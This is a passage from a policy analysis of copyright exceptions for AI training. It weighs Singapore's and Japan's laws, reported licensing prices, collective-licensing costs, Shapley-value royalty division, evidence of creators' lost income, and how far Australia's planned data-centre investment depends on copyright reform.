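| A public web page whose owner objects to training | Allowed, with a royalty once the model is on sale | Usually allowed for free | Allowed for free |
| An article, by bypassing a paywall | Outside the licence | Risky, though Article 30-4 has no express lawful-access condition | Outside the exception |
| A novel from a known pirate library | Outside the licence | Guidance warns against it | Outside the exception in most cases |

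When Parliament debated the law in 2021, Edwin Tong, then second minister for law, said that computer analysis treats works as data points. He argued that it did not harm copyright owners' commercial interests because it did not use the expressive nature of their works. The academy found nothing in the wording of the Act that limits the exception to such non-expressive uses. It pointed out that a program analysing a novel may have to record word choice and word order, which an author uses to express ideas. ChatGPT appeared about a year after the Act came into force, and Tong's argument now looks much weaker for models that can write articles and draw pictures.

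SIIA (2024), which represents information companies, objected to the rule that cancels licence terms. The publishing association STM asked the government to clarify and tighten the exception. Tong, now law minister, opened a review on 26 August 2026. *Can copyrighted works be used to train AI?* (Chee, 2026) reports his warning that large-scale use of creative works without a framework for their creation would not be good in the long term. But the consultation is mainly about how to clarify the exception and support voluntary technical protections, so repeal looks unlikely.

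The original deadline for comments was 22 October. EconoTimes' *Singapore Reviews AI Copyright Rules as Artists Set Limits on Their Work* (2026) later gave the deadline as 5 November.

### Did the exceptions attract AI companies or cost creators money?

Supporters of Singapore's exception say that legal certainty attracts AI business. In *No need to destroy books in Singapore to legally use them* (Chee, 2026), the lawyer Tony Yeo says the exception puts Singapore "on the world map". Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, says certainty is important for innovation. Both know the industry well, but Google also benefits from free training data, and neither man measures the exception's effect.

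The government's evidence is not much stronger. Its consultation paper credits the exception with supporting Singapore's move to an AI-powered economy and repeats a description of the exception as a "game-changer". That description comes from an article published on 7 December 2021, 16 days after the Act took effect, so it reflects what people hoped the law would do.

*The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a study funded by Meta, compares several legal systems, including those of Japan and Singapore. Biga projects that a completely unrestricted exception could add €1.2 trillion to the European Union's economy by 2035, while the EU's opt-out rule could add €942 billion. Both figures are gains over a system that requires prior permission, which Biga expects to slow AI development substantially. They are forecasts for Europe and do not measure what happened in Japan or Singapore.

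None of this work isolates the effect of either exception on investment or on creators' incomes. A convincing study would compare each country before and after its law changed with similar countries that kept stricter rules. It would also need to separate investment in model training from investment in sales offices and in data centres that only run finished models, and account for electricity, chips and subsidies. Investment in AI grew in many countries after ChatGPT appeared, so growth in Singapore after 2021 is weak evidence by itself that the exception attracted investment.

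A recent dispute over Japanese books shows how hard it is to credit Japan's copyright exception with attracting AI training. *Japans Verleger fordern Buchgroßhändler zum Stopp der Verkäufe an Anthropic auf* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that a subsidiary of the wholesaler Nippan sold Japanese books to Anthropic between December 2024 and December 2025, and that Japanese publishers now want such sales to stop. Japan Today's *Japan book wholesaler admits selling books to Anthropic* cites an industry source who said Nippan had confirmed selling a large number. If Anthropic scanned the books in the United States, American fair use governed the copying and Article 30-4 did not apply. The publishers would have earned the price of the books with or without the Japanese exception.

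Creators' losses are just as hard to measure, because much of the harm would be licence fees that nobody offered. Some owners can still earn money by controlling access, but the Singapore lawyer Oh Pin-Ping told Chee that owners who lock up their work "lose eyeballs", and that AI companies would probably find individual artists less attractive to license from. A Singapore illustrator who needs a public portfolio to find clients may therefore have nothing to sell to a developer. Even if her commissions fall, it would be hard to attribute the drop to section 244, since her clients can also use image generators trained in California.

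## What licences, exceptions and data centres are worth

AI companies say they cannot license everything they need, and that a country that requires them to will lose investment. Rights holders reply that licensing already works and that a copyright exception would cost them much of their income. Prices, experiments and two official assessments support parts of both arguments. But copyright law only partly determines the biggest figures in the debate, such as A$150 billion of data centres or a 23% fall in musicians' revenue.

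### The deals and their prices

AI companies and rights holders rarely publish their contracts. In its March 2026 report, the UK Government collected prices that had become public, and the Productivity Commission listed what some of the agreements allow. The table also includes a price the Wall Street Journal reported for Amazon and one Reuters reported for Shutterstock.

| Deal | Material | Reported price | What it allows |
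|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and News Corp | News | About £40 million a year | Training, and showing some articles in answers |
| Amazon and the New York Times | News and recipes | US$20–25 million a year | Training, and showing extracts |
| Microsoft and Informa, owner of Taylor & Francis | Academic journals | At least US$10 million | Training |
| Microsoft and HarperCollins | Books | US$5,000 a title | Training, if the author agrees |
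| Meta and Shutterstock | Pictures | US$25–50 million | Training |
| ElevenLabs with Merlin and Kobalt | Music | Undisclosed | Training, but users may not put artists' names or song titles in prompts |
| Udio with Universal and Warner | Music | Undisclosed | A licensed music service |

The Amazon deal and the music deals date from 2025, and the others are older. Universal and Warner sued Udio, which makes a music generator, and later signed deals with it. A lawsuit can therefore lead to a licence even if no court rules on fair use.

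News accounted for 68% of the AI licensing deals that companies announced between March 2023 and February 2025, according to CREATe, a British research centre. Images accounted for 14% and academic publishing for 7%. Academic publishers were already selling licences for text and data mining before ChatGPT existed. Their British trade body says they earned £335 million from commercial licences of this kind in 2021.

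Many of these prices also cover display or access, so they are a poor guide to what training rights alone are worth. The HarperCollins deal comes closest to a price for training alone. The publisher and the author each get US$2,500 of the US$5,000 fee for a three-year licence, which the author can refuse. Anthropic's settlement with American authors paid about US$3,100 a book, but that was for past piracy.

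Licences for pictures cost much less. In 2024 the image site Freepik told Reuters it had licensed most of its archive to two technology companies for two to four US cents a picture. If Lena Marsh, the hypothetical Cairns photographer, were offered that rate, she would earn US$600 to US$1,200 for 30,000 photographs.

AI companies are unlikely to buy licences from individual creators. Groups representing these creators told the UK Government that their members could not license work to AI companies. Developers want large catalogues that are hard to replace and whose owners can block access or afford to sue. It is often unclear whether a freelancer whose work is in such a catalogue gets a share of the licence fee. People who write on Reddit have even less claim to a share, because Reddit's terms of service let it license their posts to developers such as Google and keep the money.

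### When a licence costs more to arrange than it pays

Rod Sims, the former competition regulator, disputes the argument that there are too many copyright owners to deal with. Australasian Lawyer quotes him as saying that AI companies seem unwilling to engage with "far fewer suppliers" than supermarkets, Spotify and Netflix deal with. Whether he is right depends on how the cost of making a deal compares with the licence fee.

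Suppose a developer spends A$1,000 in staff and legal time finding one copyright owner and agreeing terms. A collecting society could instead spend A$500,000 negotiating a single licence, then A$20 a year per owner on records and payments. The table shows the first year's costs. The licence fees are invented, except the novelists' fee, which is close to the HarperCollins price.

| Owners | Fee for each | Total fees | Cost of individual deals | Cost of a collective licence |
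|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 novelists | A$7,000 | A$70 million | A$10 million | A$0.7 million |
| 10,000 photographers | A$100 | A$1 million | A$10 million | A$0.7 million |
| 1 million small websites | A$1 | A$1 million | A$1 billion | A$20.5 million |

Individual deals with the novelists add about 14% to the bill, which a large company could afford. Individual deals with the photographers cost ten times as much as the fees. A collective licence would work for the photographers, especially after the first year, when the running cost drops to A$200,000. For the websites, even the society would spend A$20 for every A$1 it paid them.

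Sims is right about books and music, and the companies are right about most of the open web. Spotify is a fair comparison for music because labels and distributors have already gathered the rights, but nobody has done this for hotel reviews or hobby blogs. Payment software might eventually help. Cloudflare is building tools that let a site set a price for each crawl, but the Productivity Commission doubted that they would reliably stop crawlers that don't pay.

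Collecting societies can handle large numbers of professionals. British societies represented more than 600,000 rights holders in 2024–25 and distributed over £2.5 billion. The UK's Copyright Licensing Agency is developing a collective licence for generative AI training. If that licence earned £10 million, split equally among 600,000 people, each would get less than £17.

The companies also argue that licences would cost too much in total. At the HarperCollins price, a licence for all 482,460 books in the Anthropic settlement would cost about US$2.4 billion. That would ruin a start-up, but it is only about 1% of what the world invested in AI in 2024. The UK government's impact assessment, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), estimates that the whole market for training data was also worth about 1% of that investment. Developers were taking most of their text for free at the time,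 so the estimate doesn't show that data would stay cheap if they all had to pay.

#### The problem of setting a precedent

According to APRA AMCOS, no major AI platform has asked for a music licence in Australia in four years. Neither argument explains this, but The Strategist's *Data centres are Australia's chance to shape AI's future* suggests that companies hold back because buying an Australian licence would concede that a market for training data exists, and American claimants could use that against the companies' fair use defence.

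Internal messages disclosed in the authors' lawsuit against Meta included an engineering director's warning that licensing even one book would weaken the company's fair use strategy. But Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed licences overseas. They can describe some of those as payment for access or display, which would be harder with a plain licence to train on songs that anyone can stream.

If The Strategist is right, a lower price would not persuade the companies to negotiate. They would also have reason to prefer a fund to a licence, because a payment that Parliament requires does not imply that training needs the copyright owner's permission.

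### What a book adds to a model

A single book adds almost nothing to a general-purpose model's abilities. In the authors' lawsuit, an expert for Meta calculated that one book changed the model's scores on standard tests by less than 0.06%, which is no more than random variation. But developers copy many books, and researchers get different results when they add or remove works in bulk.

For *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (2024), Javier de la Rosa and colleagues trained Norwegian models on different mixtures of text, some including publishers' books and newspapers, and compared them on a range of tasks. Adding books and newspapers tended to improve the models. Adding fiction seemed to make them worse, although tests of general ability may not measure what models learn from novels. Norwegian has relatively little text online, so publishers' archives probably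 matter more for Norwegian models than for English ones.

*Cloze Encounters* (2025), by Stella Jia and Abhishek Nagaraj, tested whether leading models could supply a character's name removed from passages in 12,916 books. The models did better on books in Books3, the pirated collection, than on books outside it. Jia and Nagaraj used the pattern of publication years in the collection to separate the effect of copying from that of fame. The gain was larger for less popular books, presumably because the web already contains many quotations from the popular ones.

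A developer can build a useful model using only public-domain and openly licensed text. For *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), Nikhil Kandpal, Brian Lester and colleagues assembled eight terabytes of such text and trained two models with seven billion weights each. These performed about as well as the same-sized versions of Meta's first two Llama models. Meta's models dated from 2023 and were small even then, so the result does not show that a company could build a leading model this way.

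Meta has argued that variety matters more than quality in training data. It told the U.S. Copyright Office that a model trained on licensed stock photographs might recognise an elephant in a magazine but miss one in a child's drawing. Meta gave this as an illustration rather than a test result, but it is plausible and helps explain why companies want the open web as well as publishers' catalogues.

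One author's work can be very valuable to someone who wants to imitate her. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025), by Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon, compared short passages written by trained writers and AI models in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. Expert readers, who did not know which was which, strongly preferred the human versions when the models worked only from prompts, but preferred the AI versions after the researchers trained ChatGPT further on an author's complete works. The median cost was US$81 per author. A flat fee per title would not reflect the difference in value between one novel among millions in a training set and a novelist's complete works used to build a model that imitates her.

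### How to divide the money

Pricing a work by removing it and measuring how much worse the model gets undervalues works that resemble each other. Suppose a model's news answers score 0 without newspapers, 10 with either of two newspapers, and 12 with both. Removing one newspaper lowers the score by only 2, so the two newspapers' separate values add up to 4, even though removing both would lower the score by 12.

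The Shapley value, a method from game theory, deals with this by averaging over the order in which contributors arrive. A newspaper that comes first adds 10, and one that comes second adds 2:

(10 + 2) ÷ 2 = 6

Each paper gets 6, and the shares add up to the full 12. In *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024), Jiachen Wang and colleagues proposed dividing royalties this way and tried it on image generators.

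The arithmetic also explains the two sides' bargaining positions. A developer that negotiates with one newspaper at a time can offer each a price close to 2, while a society that represents both can ask for up to 12. Rights holders therefore have an economic reason to negotiate collectively, even when each is large enough to negotiate alone.

The exact method is impractical as a payment system at scale because it needs a score for every combination of contributors, and 20 contributors have 1,048,576 combinations. Researchers use approximations, but two reasonable ones can give the same author different shares. The result also depends on what the score measures. For example, a cookbook adds little to a model's score on a mathematics test but a lot to its value in a recipe service. A collecting society would probably find it cheaper, and easier to defend to its members, to pay equal shares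 or, if developers disclosed their training data, to pay each owner by the number of their works in it.

### Forecast losses and observed ones

The best-known estimates of the harm to creators are forecasts that creators' organisations paid for. The Productivity Commission reviewed two of them. CISAC, the international confederation of collecting societies, predicted that by 2028 AI would reduce creators' revenue by 24% in music and 21% in film and television. APRA AMCOS's consultants predicted a 23% fall for musicians in Australia and New Zealand.

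Both compare the future with a world that has no AI, so they can't show what an exception would cost. Composers could lose the same work to a model trained entirely on licensed music. To measure the cost of an exception, a study would have to compare AI with licences against AI without them. The Australian Society of Authors says copyright industries are worth A$124 billion, or 6.8% of the economy, but that is the size of the industries, not the amount at risk.

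Surveys suggest that some creators are already losing work to AI. In a 2024 survey by Britain's Society of Authors, just over 40% of translators and just under 40% of illustrators said AI had reduced their income. In an American survey, 14% of voice actors said they had lost a job to a synthetic voice in the previous year. Respondents chose whether to take part, so people with a grievance may be over-represented, and they judged for themselves whether AI was the cause. Some creators also find AI useful, and 38% of the musicians APRA AMCOS surveyed used it in their work.

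Economists have better evidence from online job platforms, where they can compare occupations before and after a new AI product appears. In *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (2024), Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou found that freelancers in occupations exposed to AI on the platform Upwork got about 2% fewer jobs and earned about 5% less. In *Who Is AI Replacing?*, Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu reported that within eight months of ChatGPT's release, postings for writing and coding jobs had fallen 21% relative to jobs that AI could not easily do. Postings for image work fell 17% after image generators arrived.

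These losses are real, but they are losses of commissions rather than royalties. An illustrator who loses a logo job to AI can't claim copyright in a logo she didn't draw. A training licence could pay her for the use of her pictures in training the AI, but at a few cents a picture it would not replace the income from the job.

Websites have lost readers too. Similarweb, a company that measures web traffic, found that the share of news searches ending without a click to another site rose from 56% in May 2024, when Google began showing AI summaries, to 69% a year later. The share that did lead to a click therefore fell by about 30%. Cloudflare told the Productivity Commission in October 2025 that OpenAI's crawlers fetched 820 pages for every visitor they sent back, Anthropic's fetched 32,000 and Google's fetched five. Publishers lose advertising and also pay for the extra server traffic. Much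 of this damage comes from chatbots and search engines that use current articles to answer questions, so a rule that covered only training would not fix it.

If creators' incomes fall far enough, they will produce less for future AI models to learn from. The UK government cites a theoretical model by Yang and Zhang (2025) in which weak copyright improves AI while existing text is plentiful, but slows progress once new text becomes scarce. The model does not show how soon that slowdown might come.

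### How much of the A$150 billion depends on copyright

The figure of A$150 billion for Australian data centres circulates in several forms. Australasian Lawyer describes it as investment that AI could attract over the next decade. Cryptopolitan's *Australia's heightened interest in AI sparks hope for the country's economic growth* (2026) attributes it to the Commonwealth Bank, which applied it to plans for nearly six gigawatts of capacity. Other estimates range widely:

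- The Clean Energy Finance Corporation, a government-owned investor, expects A$85–135 billion within ten years, according to Pinsent Masons' *Australian government unveils prioritised support for 'national interest' data centres*.
- Oxford Economics counts over A$75 billion of projects under way and another A$195 billion proposed, according to 新浪网's *AI算力需求助推澳洲数据中心扩张，在建拟建投资合计超2700亿澳元* (2026).

The bank published its estimate in February 2026, more than three months after the government had ruled out a text and data mining exception. Investors were evidently making plans under the existing law, so it would be wrong to count the whole A$150 billion as a benefit of changing it.

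Most data centres store files, run business software and run trained models, rather than train large models on copyright works. Customers may want these services hosted in Australia for speed or to keep their data under Australian law. Training doesn't depend on where users are, so a company can do it wherever the law, power and chips suit it best. In May 2025 the United States had almost three quarters of the world's AI computing power. All countries outside the United States, China and the European Union, including Australia, together had less than 7%.

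The amount that depends on copyright could still be large. Gilbert + Tobin report that Anthropic wants to make Australia its second-largest training base and has sought 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, nearly a quarter of the bank's six gigawatts. In Capital Brief's *Turning point Anthropic's Australian ambitions collide with copyright wall*, the head of the industry body Data Centres Australia compared that capacity to almost the entire existing industry, but warned that the investment might not proceed. Anthropic could also use some of the capacity to run Claude, which would not require a change to the law.

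#### Power, land and approvals

In his *Speech to Sydney Institute*, the assistant technology minister, Andrew Charlton, said investors are spending billions on buildings that must stay useful for 30 years. He said they therefore want political stability, security and renewable power above all, and he did not mention copyright.

Power is the hardest thing to supply to data centres. In New South Wales alone, 44 projects would need 11 gigawatts, close to four times the output of Australia's largest coal-fired power station. Charlton accepts that not all of them will be built. Neighbours also object to noise and diesel generators. One proposal in Lane Cove West, Sydney, drew 374 objections and nine submissions in support. Foreign companies also need investment approval. In *AI data centres in Australia*, Mallesons asks for clearer guidance on that approval and a quick solution on copyright.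 The government says its new national standards will speed up approvals, according to Austrade's *Australia to develop world-first framework for AI investment*.

Singapore has one of the world's broadest copyright exceptions, but it stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because it was short of land and electricity. It later resumed approvals only for the most efficient projects. Australia, by contrast, has plenty of land and sunlight but a strict copyright law.

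For general-purpose training, though, companies cannot solve the copyright problem by paying more, as they can with electricity, because they cannot buy licences from owners they cannot find. The UK government concluded that Britain's similar law effectively prevents companies from training foundation models there. AI companies have a good argument that training on that scale requires copyright reform, but a much weaker one that reform alone would bring it about.

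Ministers also have some leverage, as the former industry minister Ed Husic said in The Next Web's *Australia's AI copyright fight now has a datacentre price tag*, where he warned against rushing into a deal. His argument is strongest for data centres that run models, because companies have already committed to those. A company that only wants to train models can more easily go elsewhere.

### What stays in the country

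If a company builds a A$10 billion data centre and spends A$7 billion of that on imported servers, the project adds A$3 billion to national output. Economists count the full A$10 billion as investment but subtract the imports. Charlton said imports of server racks had already helped push Australia into its first trade deficit in ten years.

Building a data centre creates jobs for a few years. AirTrunk, a data-centre operator, expects its second Melbourne site to support more than 4,000 workers. A centre needs very few workers once it opens, and Charlton called permanent jobs a weak argument for building one. During construction, data centres also compete with housing for electricians and builders.

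Some of the income from data centres stays in Australia. AirTrunk plans another site, costing more than A$5 billion, at Kemps Creek in western Sydney. ABC News (2026) reports that AirTrunk is American-owned, but the land belongs to IFM Investors, which Australian pension funds own. Power companies and landlords will earn money from such projects for decades.

The economist Saul Eslake expects most of the profits from AI itself to go overseas, according to 蕃新聞's *澳洲數據中心熱潮投資千億美元 AI效益與能源挑戰浮現* (2026), which summarises a Sydney Morning Herald analysis. Mining companies pay royalties for Australian minerals, but data centres pay nothing comparable. To get a share of the profits, a government could charge for training permits or tax the supply of AI services. Only the permit charge would depend on companies training in Australia.

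Charlton mainly argues that data centres, like railways, matter for what they make possible elsewhere. Training in Australia could attract researchers and give the country more say over how models behave. But businesses can get most of the productivity gains from models trained abroad. The Productivity Commission expects AI to add more than A$116 billion to the economy over a decade, and thinks most of the benefit will come from using models rather than training them. That estimate supports a copyright exception only if the exception changes which models Australians can use.

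### What the official assessments could not measure

The UK government had to assess all four of its copyright options but did not put a monetary value on any of them. It compared each option with two possible futures. In the first, foreign law stays permissive and licensing remains limited. In the second, lawsuits and better blocking tools make developers buy more licences. A British exception would cost creators little in the first future and much more in the second, but officials could not say which was more likely.

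Officials also lacked basic facts, because contracts are secret, nobody knows how many copyright owners would opt out, and there was little evidence on how copyright affects small firms that adapt existing models. Officials knew of no leading model that a company had trained in a British data centre, so they had no existing activity to measure. In surveys, about a third of British AI start-ups said they were considering moving abroad, but more of them gave funding and access to a larger market as reasons than gave regulation. Only about 1% of businesses said copyright risks were stopping or delaying their use of AI.

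The assessment also suggests how much Britain could lose if developers withdrew their models to avoid strict rules on imported models. Officials put the possible gains from AI adoption at £55–140 billion in 2030, so losing even 2% of that would cost £1.1–2.8 billion in a year, while the world market for training data was worth £2.2 billion. This is an argument against strict import rules, but it doesn't support an exception for training in Britain.

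Some research links broad exceptions to investment. American academics found that technology and hardware firms in countries with fair use spent 5.25% more on research and development. But those countries may differ in other ways, and the United States would have a large technology industry under almost any copyright law.

The Productivity Commission found no modelling of how a copyright change would affect AI training investment in Australia. It relied on a British estimate by the consultancy Europe Economics, which expected a commercial exception to raise investment in data mining by £0.8–1.8 billion. The Commission called this very modest for an economy of Britain's size. Australia's economy is about half as large, so a proportional estimate would be roughly A$0.8–1.7 billion, or around 1% of the A$150 billion. Averages are a poor way to predict the decisions of three or four companies,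 and one large training centre could make this estimate far too low.

The Commission also could not tell whether AI would raise or lower creators' overall incomes. It wanted three years of monitoring, which would end in late 2028, long after draft legislation is expected.
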